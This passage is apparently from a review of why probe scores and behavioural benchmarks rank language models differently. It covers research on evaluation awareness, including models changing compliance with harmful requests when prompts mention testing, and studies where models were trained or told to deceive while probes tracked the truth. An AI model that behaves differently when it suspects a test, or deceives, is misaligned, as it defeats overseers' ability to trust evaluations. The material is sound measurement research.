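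| Framing effect | 200 harmful requests, each in five versions | Change in how often the model complies |
| Rewording effect | 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset | Change in the model's accuracy |
| Probe signal | Some of the same 400 questions | AUROC of the probe at its best layer |

Like Manek's, the probe uses the difference-of-averages method from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Manek used one set of questions for both scores, but here the probe signal is measured on the 400 questions and behavioural detection on the chat conversations.

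On those conversations, 24 of the 37 models did significantly better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised a model's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07. Only 381 of the 666 pairs of models differed significantly, so the order within the other 43% of pairs could be noise.

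Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. Test prompts often look like benchmark questions, so a model can detect many of them without understanding their purpose. The format-controlled prompts include casual prompts that are tests and benchmark-style prompts that are not. On this set, AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama 3.1 8B (both instruction-tuned). Both models identified over 90% of the benchmark-style test prompts, but they also labelled nearly all the benchmark-style deployment prompts as tests. The highest AUROC of any model was 0.622, and Phi-4-mini scored only 0.329. With thousands of prompts, a score that low can't be bad luck, so Phi-4-mini must have relied on misleading features of the prompts.

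The framing experiment tested whether models respond differently to a harmful request when the prompt describes it as, for example, a real situation or a graded test. Across 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. These results depend on how the researchers scored the replies. A language-model judge found 21 significant changes among 140 comparisons, while a keyword search found one.

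The ranking by probe score was very different from the behavioural ranking. The probe's AUROC was highest for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.860, although models of that size were near chance at judging the conversations. Qwen3 14B, the best behavioural detector, ranked 31st of 36 by probe score.

### Do the correlations show separate abilities?

Only one of the 15 correlations between the six measures was significant. The table shows that correlation and the two most relevant others, with approximate intervals calculated as if the models were independent.

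| Measures compared | Spearman's rho | p | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural detection and probe signal | −0.11 | 0.54 | −0.44 to 0.25 |
| Behavioural detection and format-controlled detection | −0.18 | 0.32 | −0.51 to 0.19 |
| Behavioural detection and framing effect | −0.79 | < 0.001 | −0.89 to −0.61 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related abilities rather than a single one. They base this on correlations, each across 32 to 36 models. The number of distinct models is slightly smaller because Qwen3 models count twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. The 36 probe scores, for example, come from 31 distinct models. The correlations don't depend on the analysis of individual internal features, which concentrated on two small Gemma models, far too few to support the conclusion.

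That is enough to make strong agreement between the probe and behavioural detection unlikely, but not to show that the two are unrelated. If the true rho between two measures were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 60% of the time, so 14 non-significant correlations are weaker evidence of separate abilities than they appear.

The probe ranking is also unstable. For ten Gemma models, Nayan and colleagues report probe scores on both the original questions and the format-controlled prompts. The two sets put only 29 of the 45 model pairs in the same order (tau = 0.29, p = 0.29). If two rankings from the same kind of probe agree this poorly, a disagreement between a probe ranking and a behavioural ranking is weak evidence about whether the model has two separate abilities.

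Rewording the questions can change how the models rank. In one version, the model was told that it was in a test and that training might change its values. With this wording, the probe AUROC for the untuned Gemma 3 12B rose by 0.137, moving it from seventh to first among the ten Gemma models. The average change in AUROC for this version was only 0.008, and Nayan and colleagues call the effect of rewording on the probes negligible.

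AUROC also depends on the type of probe. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the difference-of-averages probe had an AUROC of 0.707 on the original questions, while a logistic regression probe fitted to questions of that kind reached 0.996. The logistic regression probe stayed above 0.98 on reworded questions, even though the rewording cut the model's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. The model's hidden states therefore still distinguished the two kinds of question when its answers didn't. However, if logistic regression probes worked this well in every model, their scores would be too close together to rank the models.

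Scores on the rewording measure barely changed for any Qwen3 model. In one version, Qwen3 1.7B's share of "yes" answers rose from 0% to 100%, yet its accuracy on deployment questions did not change. If most of its replies had been usable, so many new "yes" answers would have sharply reduced that accuracy. Most likely, nearly all the replies were unusable, in which case a score of zero doesn't mean that Qwen3 resisted the rewording.

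These results show that an evaluator can't substitute one of these scores for another. The claim that the scores measure separate abilities needs stronger evidence, ideally from probe and behavioural scores on the same items, with each ranking checked for repeatability.

The only significant correlation was between two behavioural measures. Models better at recognising tests changed their compliance less when the framing changed. This is surprising because the usual worry is that test recognition makes behaviour less consistent. The correlation was still −0.77 after controlling for model size, and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Differences in training quality could explain it, since a better-trained model may both understand the conversations and refuse harmful requests regardless of their wording.

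Nayan and colleagues also altered the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B while it judged the conversations. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness at three layers lowered its AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random direction gave 0.685. Hidden states can therefore affect how well one model recognises tests, even if probe scores don't predict which models recognise them best.

### Agreement between models and agreement between items

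A probe can agree with behaviour across models, when models with higher probe scores also show more of the behaviour, or within a single model, when the behaviour appears on the prompts with higher probe readings.

This invented example shows how much probe readings and a judge's scores can differ. Each model receives four prompts. The probe produces a reading for each prompt, and the judge scores how clearly the model's reply mentions being tested.

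| Model | Probe readings | Average | Spoken awareness, case 1 | Average | Spoken awareness, case 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2.5 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8.5 |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 | 5, 7, 4, 6 | 5.5 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8.5 | 8, 10, 7, 9 | 8.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |

In case 1, the averages rank the models identically, but the correlation across prompts is zero within every model. In case 2, the probe predicts the order of the prompts perfectly within every model, but the averages rank the models in reverse. Pooling all 12 prompts doesn't help, because in case 1 it gives a Pearson correlation of 0.83 that comes entirely from differences between the models. The study of occupational bias by Sivakumar and colleagues was a milder version of case 2. The correlations were at least 0.94 within each model, but the two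 measures ranked the models differently.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied both kinds of agreement in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. At its best layer, the probe separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, compared with about 0.5 for random directions.

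Each model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. To measure spoken awareness, GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0 to 3 on how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0.

Heidari and colleagues say that the two measures agree when averaged. Every model had both a usable probe and some spoken awareness, and both measures rose after the Olmo 3 models had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. The share of responses with any spoken awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

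This is limited evidence of agreement between models. All six models scored above zero on both measures, but this does not show whether the measures rank them in the same order, and Heidari and colleagues report no correlation across the six. The Olmo results amount to two before-and-after comparisons, because the probe's direction hardly changed in the later stages of training (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). In the larger Olmo model, spoken awareness rose again to 6.1% in the final reasoning stage, while the probe's performance stayed about the same.

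Heidari and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the probe reading for each prompt and the judge's scores for the responses. Even at the best layer, Spearman's rho was below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and every Olmo training stage.

These correlations look weaker than they are, because so many responses tied at 0. If a share $q$ of responses show any awareness and the rest show none, then even a probe that ranked every aware response above every other one would reach only about

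$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}.$$

The table gives this limit for each model, along with results from a second judge that Heidari and colleagues tried on some of the models.

| Model | Responses with any spoken awareness | Highest possible rho | By the second judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.1% | 0.41 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 0.39 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.3% | 0.39 | 3.2% |
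| Olmo 3 7B | 3.2% | 0.31 | 57.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 0.20 | not reported |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.2% | 0.07 | not reported |

A rho below 0.19 is therefore uninformative for Nemotron, whose rho could not have exceeded 0.07. The strongest result, 0.188 for Qwen3 32B, is nearly half the maximum possible for that model. It corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for telling responses that mention a test from those that don't.

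The comparison with random directions is better evidence of weak agreement. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was lower than the best from ten sets of random directions. Even in Qwen3 32B, random directions reached a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. One possible reason is that some types of MASK prompt, such as requests to confirm an earlier answer, lead to more talk of testing, and almost any direction in the hidden states might partly separate types of prompt.

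All the prompts in this comparison were tests. A probe can be good at separating tests from ordinary conversations without being able to predict which of two tests a model will remark on. A fairer check of agreement between items would include ordinary conversations, although differences in topic and style between the two kinds of prompt could then produce a correlation on their own.

As in the Llama experiment, changing the hidden states had a clearer effect than the correlations would lead one to expect. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the hidden states of four models towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction, the average judge score rose by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The results for Qwen3 32B were irregular, and some settings produced empty responses.

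It is still unclear whether the probe and spoken awareness rank different models alike. More prompts would make the correlation within each model more precise, but would not make up for having only six models. The behavioural ranking also depends on the judge. The second judge, which used a scale from 0 to 100 and looser instructions, agreed with the first on the order of only three of the six pairs among the Qwen3 and Olmo models. It gave high scores to Olmo responses that discussed their instructions or assigned role without mentioning a test. Of 80 responses that the first judge scored 0 and the second scored at least 75, only four explicitly referred to an evaluation, so the first judge's ranking is the better one to compare with a probe.

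## Why the two rankings come apart

Apart from noise, a probe ranking and a behavioural ranking differ when some factor changes one score but not the other, and affects some models more than others. Researchers have found at least six such factors. They have different remedies, so an evaluator who finds a weak correlation needs to know which ones caused it.

### A misplaced threshold

A model that must answer YES or NO computes a score, called a logit, for each word, and the word with the higher logit is the more probable. The difference between the two is the margin:

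$$m(x) = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO}).$$

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the margin separates questions whose correct answer is YES from the others, and on whether zero falls between the two groups.

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the two curves are $d$ apart, and the point midway between them lies $c$ above zero. If half the questions deserve a YES, then

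$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2} + c\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2} - c\right)\right], \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The offset $c$ affects accuracy but not AUROC, which can reverse the order of two models, as in this invented example:

| Model | Separation $d$ | Offset $c$ | AUROC of the margin | Accuracy |
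| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 65% |
| B | 1.5 | 0 | 0.86 | 77% |

Model A separates the questions better but answers YES too often, so a benchmark would rank it below B.

In one extreme case, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Villuri and colleagues found that its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. They then compared the model's answers, its output probabilities and its hidden states, three levels of access to the same judgement that they call a ladder.

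| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after shifting the cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Most of the smallest model's problem is in how its probabilities are turned into answers. The new cutoff fixes this, and an evaluator can find it without looking at any hidden states. If the correct answer to half the questions is YES, the evaluator doesn't need to know which ones, because setting the cutoff at the median margin works just as well.

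Only the gap between probabilities and hidden states is evidence of concealed knowledge, meaning information in the model that its output probabilities don't show. That gap is about 0.08 in the smallest model and 0.01 in the two larger ones, where the 95% intervals barely exclude zero. These gaps may overstate concealed knowledge because the probe, unlike the margin, was trained on labelled examples. Villuri and colleagues also read a different token in the smallest model than in the other two, which could explain part of the change with size.

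A misplaced threshold makes behavioural rankings depend heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy (Spearman's rho = −0.93), while the AUROC of the margin changed much less. Correcting the offset cut the standard deviation of the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect on the smallest model, moving its average margin almost exactly to zero and raising its accuracy to 82%.

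Shifting the cutoff doesn't help when the margin ranks valid and invalid conclusions in reverse. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin still separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly, but the model attached the wrong letter to each.

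A misplaced threshold could also explain some of the near-chance accuracies in Manek's table, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, just like one that guessed. The margin between the two answer words would show which of these models could tell the items apart.

### Asking a question against measuring a probability

Even when a test reads a model's probabilities, asking the model a question can change the result. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what six models had learned about English. The direct way is to give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The other way is to ask the model a question about the sentence, such as which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy scored both from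 probabilities, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the result.

The direct measurement nearly always did as well as the questions or better. The two methods also agreed less on individual items as the questions became less like a direct measurement. On grammar questions, models that scored above chance did better when shown a good and a bad sentence together than when judging one sentence at a time. A misplaced threshold may be part of the reason, since a model that tends to answer "Yes" can still pick the better of two sentences.

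Hu and Levy conclude that when a model fails a question asking it to judge a sentence, this is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested. They used older models and prompts without worked examples, so the gap between what a model knows and how it answers may be smaller in current models. But if an evaluator asks models to judge sentences, the behavioural ranking also reflects how well each model handles questions about language, which a probe for grammar does not test.

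### Replies in the wrong format

A model can also lose marks because the scoring software can't find an answer in its reply. This is why the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell behind the 4-billion-parameter one on the logic questions when both wrote freely. When the software did find an answer, the larger model was right 93.7% of the time, about as often as the smaller one. The same problem probably explains the below-chance scores on prompted BLiMP in HELM.

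The format also matters even when models follow it. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,000 nouns with two tasks. In one, a model saw a noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the other, it wrote five words of its own choosing in response to the noun. The researchers used each set of responses to estimate how similar every pair of nouns was for the model, then compared these estimates with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states.

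The multiple-choice responses matched the hidden states much better than the free responses did. About 98% of responses were usable in both tasks, so poor compliance can't explain the difference. Schiekiera and colleagues point to how much information each task provides. The multiple-choice task compared every noun with every other noun exactly once, so it gave some information about every pair. In the free-response task, models could answer with any word, and two nouns often had few responses in common.

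This comparison shows that the same hidden states can seem closely or loosely related to behaviour, depending on how the evaluator collects the behaviour. The comparison was within each model, so it doesn't show that changing the format would improve agreement between rankings.

### Information the model doesn't use

The probe ranking can differ from the behavioural one even when both scores are accurate, because some models may use the information in their hidden states more than others do. Researchers can test whether models differ in this way by intervening on the hidden states.

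In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the internal representations of BERT, an early language model. The same information is often readable along several directions, so they fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted a new probe to the rest, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

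| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT relied on part of speech to predict words, since removing information about it did far more damage than removing random directions. A probe could read where phrases start almost as easily, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. The result for grammatical links is less clear, because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful.

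Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model (rho = 0.09). But they had only six properties, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.85. The result for phrase starts is better evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't need for a task.

*LEACE* (2023) later cast doubt on the removal method by repeating the part-of-speech experiment with a technique that removes information more precisely. It found the effect concentrated in layer 11, although probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. The layer with the highest probe score can therefore be one where the information matters little to the output.

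Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well these interventions work. A good one has high completeness $C$, which means that it fully changes the target property, and high selectivity $S$, which means that it leaves other properties alone. Here selectivity has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's. Canby and colleagues combine the two into a reliability score,

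$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An intervention on "the boy with the keys", for example, should change whether the hidden state represents "boy" as singular or plural without affecting "keys". An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 would have a reliability of only 0.45.

No method was reliable at every layer of BERT. Methods that replaced one value of a property with another, such as singular with plural, were more reliable throughout than methods that erased the property. Erasure can mislead because it may leave some of the information intact, so the output doesn't change, or damage something else, so the output changes a lot.

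### Models that differ in how much they use

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compare several models on both readability and use, which is rare. They tested whether they could read the category, France, from a model's hidden state for an item such as "Paris". They then subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now gave Germany a higher probability. They kept only examples whose underlying questions all four models could answer. The table averages the scores over five subject areas.

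| Model | Category read correctly | Rank | Answer changed as intended | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 2 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 4 | 0.49 | 2 |

The models differ by 0.09 in how readable the information is, but by 0.27 in how often changing it changes the answer. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs of models. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the table shows how a ranking could change if the evaluator cared about whether the information affects answers. The table doesn't prove that Qwen3 14B doesn't use the category, since the model could also store the same information in other directions.

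A probe can also combine information that affects a model's answer with information that doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of simpler features, to find which features the probe relied on and which most influenced the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

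Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random features. On data not used to choose the features, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 9%. Some difference was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", as they would be if the removal had only moved the model's threshold. The small overlap between the lists is therefore more informative than the effects of removing features.

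Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, pushed hidden states along a probe's direction in six Pythia models, each at eight points in its training. In 43 of the 48 cases, the push had no more effect on the answer than random pushes of the same size. This shows that a direction that is good for reading information from a model is often poor for controlling its answers. Xun deliberately used a simple intervention at a single layer, so the result doesn't rule out that the models used the information.

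A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects, and swapped hidden states between images. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states for the objects changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the number from them. In the final layer, probes could read the number easily, but swapping had no effect. A low probe score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't affect the model's output.

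### A probe that follows the wrong label

A probe learns whatever separates the examples it is fitted on. If two properties always occur together in those examples, the labels don't determine which one it learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a probe's score.

Jayabahu's models played a game in which the prompt gave them a secret number, 0 or 1. They were supposed to tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one.

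| Speaker | Secret number | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on these conversations could be detecting either one. Adding more of them would not show which. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

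Jayabahu used rewards to train several models to play the game, then fitted two probes to each model, one on conversations with allies only and the other on conversations with both allies and rivals. The table shows how well the probes detected the truth in new conversations with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe fitted on allies | AUROC, probe fitted on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
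| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |

Gemma still represented the truth after it learned to deceive, since the second probe recovered the truth perfectly in all four models. The first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in Gemma is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so, despite its name, that probe tracked the prescribed answer rather than the truth.

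The first probe's ranking mostly reflects which of the two properties the probe happened to follow in each model, rather than how well each model represents the truth. Training details could change which property it follows. Another Llama 3.1 8B, trained with different settings, scored 0.815 instead of 0.056. That version and Mistral had not learned the game properly and gave rivals the same number whatever the secret was.

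Ordinary validation would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu also gave one Llama model 14 different sets of instructions and compared a probe fitted separately for each set with a single fixed probe. For one set, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals, the separately fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the fixed probe had one of 0.986. Keeping one probe fixed is a useful check when only the prompt changes, but it can't be used to rank different models because their hidden states have different widths and meanings. For those rankings, the fitting examples have to separate the two properties.

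The second probe's perfect scores need some qualification. The probe was fitted on about twice as many examples as the first, including labelled examples of deception, which an evaluator may not have. The secret number was also in the prompt, so the probe may have detected a copy of the input rather than the model's judgement. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because when Gemma had to work the number out from a comparison, the probe's score stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. But Gemma had been told to deceive, and did so only some of the time.

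### Unequal preparation for the task

Models also differ in how much they were trained on questions like those in a benchmark, and their scores reflect this training as well as their ability. One developer may have used thousands of similar questions, while another used none.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed much of this difference by fine-tuning every model on the same examples before testing it. They fine-tuned 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned versions.

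Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. This means that two benchmarks typically ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% after. Tau rose most for some of the benchmarks that had agreed least with the rest, such as NQ-Open, a question-answering test whose average tau went from 0.23 to 0.74.

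Fine-tuning may have made the benchmarks better at measuring general potential but worse at telling skills apart. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on that factor. Two benchmarks for different skills agreed nearly as well as two for the same skill. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that each benchmark became a better measure of the skill it was meant to test.

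An evaluator fits a probe to every model's hidden states in the same way, using labelled examples of the task, whereas an ordinary benchmark involves no such fitting. A probe ranking might therefore agree better with the benchmark ranking after the models have had equal fine-tuning than before it.

Zhang and colleagues did not use probes, so they didn't test whether unequal preparation makes the two rankings differ. In the number study by Yuchi and colleagues, the probe ranking predicted the models' order after fine-tuning no better than chance. This gives the explanation little support, but a study of seven models is weak evidence either way. A better test would use the same examples to fit the probes and fine-tune the models, then compare the probe ranking with behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If the probe ranking matched behaviour more closely after fine-tuning, unequal preparation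 would be a likely cause of the earlier disagreement.

Other explanations would also be possible, because fine-tuning can fix thresholds and teach the answer format, much as four worked examples did for the smallest Qwen3 model. An evaluator can separate these effects by correcting the threshold first and then measuring how much fine-tuning adds.

### Scores at the floor or ceiling

A test can't rank models that all fail it or all pass it. Xun's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every Pythia model at every point in training. The AUROC of the models' own answer margins varied much more, levelling off near 0.71 in the 1-billion-parameter model but reaching 0.968 at 2.8 billion and 0.909 at 12 billion. The probes' scores differed so little between models that a weak correlation between the two rankings would be almost inevitable.

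Sampling error makes small differences between near-perfect scores unreliable. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.990 has a standard error of about 0.005, so a second model with 0.995 may not be any better. More items would reduce the error, but harder items usually help more because they spread out the models' scores. Description length can also distinguish models whose probes are equally accurate.

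When models score at the floor of a benchmark, the evaluator has to find out whether they really lack the ability. Villuri and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model a second task, in which an ant followed a list of moves on a grid and the model had to say whether a given final position was correct. It again answered YES every time. That answer had hidden a good deal of information on the logic questions, but on the ant task with four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe only 0.58, so a new cutoff or a better prompt could recover little. With two or three moves, the figures rose to 0.59 and 0.70.

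A behavioural ranking would treat the three cases alike because accuracy is about 50% in each, but the scores have different explanations. On the logic questions, the main problem was a misplaced threshold. The long paths were too hard. On the short paths, the hidden states held some information that the output did not show.

### How to tell the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same set of models, so it makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Tallying the answers, counting unusable replies and plotting the scores take minutes and need no new runs. Reading the probabilities of the answer words takes one more pass through each model. Interventions and fine-tuning take the most work, and are worth doing mainly when the rankings still disagree after the simpler checks.

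| Cause | Test that reveals it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced threshold | One answer dominates, and accuracy is low although the margin has a high AUROC | Choose the cutoff on separate items, or rank models by the AUROC of the margin |
| Wrong answer format | Many replies are unusable, and scores rise when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the options | Restrict the possible answers, and report the share of usable replies |
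| Unused information | Changing the property in the hidden states leaves the answers the same, although a separate probe confirms the change | Report the effect of the intervention beside the probe score |
| Probe follows another label | The probe fails on examples where the construct and the other label disagree | Include such examples when fitting the probe |
| Unequal preparation | Agreement rises after every model gets the same fine-tuning, even with thresholds already corrected | Prepare all models equally, and report the rankings before and after |
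| Floor or ceiling | Scores bunch near chance or the maximum, and the ranking changes between random halves of the items | Use easier or harder items, chosen on a separate set of models |

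## What weak agreement means for relying on one kind of evidence

A single correlation can't show that a probe or a benchmark doesn't work, even when the two rank models differently. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests and solved it by looking at several correlations together.

### The validity argument

Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both, because a test is also invalid if it correlates too highly with tests of something else.

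Their reasoning was that every test combines a construct with a method. As a simple model, a score is

$$x = aT + bM + e,$$

where $T$ is the construct, $M$ is whatever the method adds and $e$ is noise. Suppose these parts are independent, $x$, $T$ and $M$ each have a variance of 1, and the two constructs correlate at $\varphi$. Then the expected correlations are:

- $a^2$ for the same construct measured by different methods
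- $a^2\varphi + b^2$ for different constructs measured by the same method
- $a^2\varphi$ for different constructs measured by different methods

The method effect $b^2$ can be larger than the effect of the trait being measured, as it was in a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed. Schoolchildren rated each other's character and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy.

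A multitrait-multimethod matrix shows all these correlations together. Here is an invented example for 20 models, with two constructs (grammar and arithmetic) and two methods (a benchmark and a probe). The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the others are values of Spearman's rho.

| | Grammar benchmark | Arithmetic benchmark | Grammar probe | Arithmetic probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
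| Grammar benchmark | (0.90) | | | |
| Arithmetic benchmark | 0.50 | (0.90) | | |
| Grammar probe | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Arithmetic probe | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

1. Different methods of measuring the same construct should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.65 and 0.60.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests with neither construct nor method in common (0.25 and 0.30).
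3. They should also be higher than the ones between different constructs measured by the same method (0.50 and 0.40). This is harder to satisfy because a shared method raises the correlation.
4. The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Testing this takes at least three constructs, since two have only one correlation between them.

The example meets the first three conditions, but 20 models are too few to be confident about that. The 95% interval around 0.65 is about 0.28 to 0.85, which includes every other correlation in the table except 0.25. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original method for lacking significance tests and not separating noise from real differences. Their improved version addresses both problems, but they demonstrate it on 18,047 people, far more than the number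 of models anyone could probe.

Now suppose the grammar probe and benchmark still correlate at 0.65, but the two benchmarks correlate at 0.85, the two probes at 0.80, and the pairs that share neither skill nor method at 0.62 and 0.63. An evaluator who had tested only grammar would see the same 0.65 as before and might conclude that the probe measures grammar. But the full matrix shows that the probe correlates almost as strongly with the arithmetic benchmark.

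In a third version, the grammar correlation drops to 0.10 and everything else stays as in the table. Probes and benchmarks still agree on arithmetic, so they can agree for these models. Something is wrong with the grammar comparison, but the matrix doesn't show whether the probe is bad, the benchmark is bad, or the two measure different parts of grammar.

The evaluator could add a third method by asking people to grade the grammar in text that the models write. If these grades agreed with only one of the other two methods, the method they disagreed with would be more likely to be the problem. If they agreed moderately with both, the probe and the benchmark would probably be measuring different parts of grammar.

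### What researchers have found about AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

Capability benchmarks met the first condition but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other but often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often failed even the first condition, with correlations near or below zero between some tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may cover several unrelated things.

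The scoring method also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When benchmarks were grouped only by whether a language-model judge scored them, measuring the same concept no longer predicted agreement.

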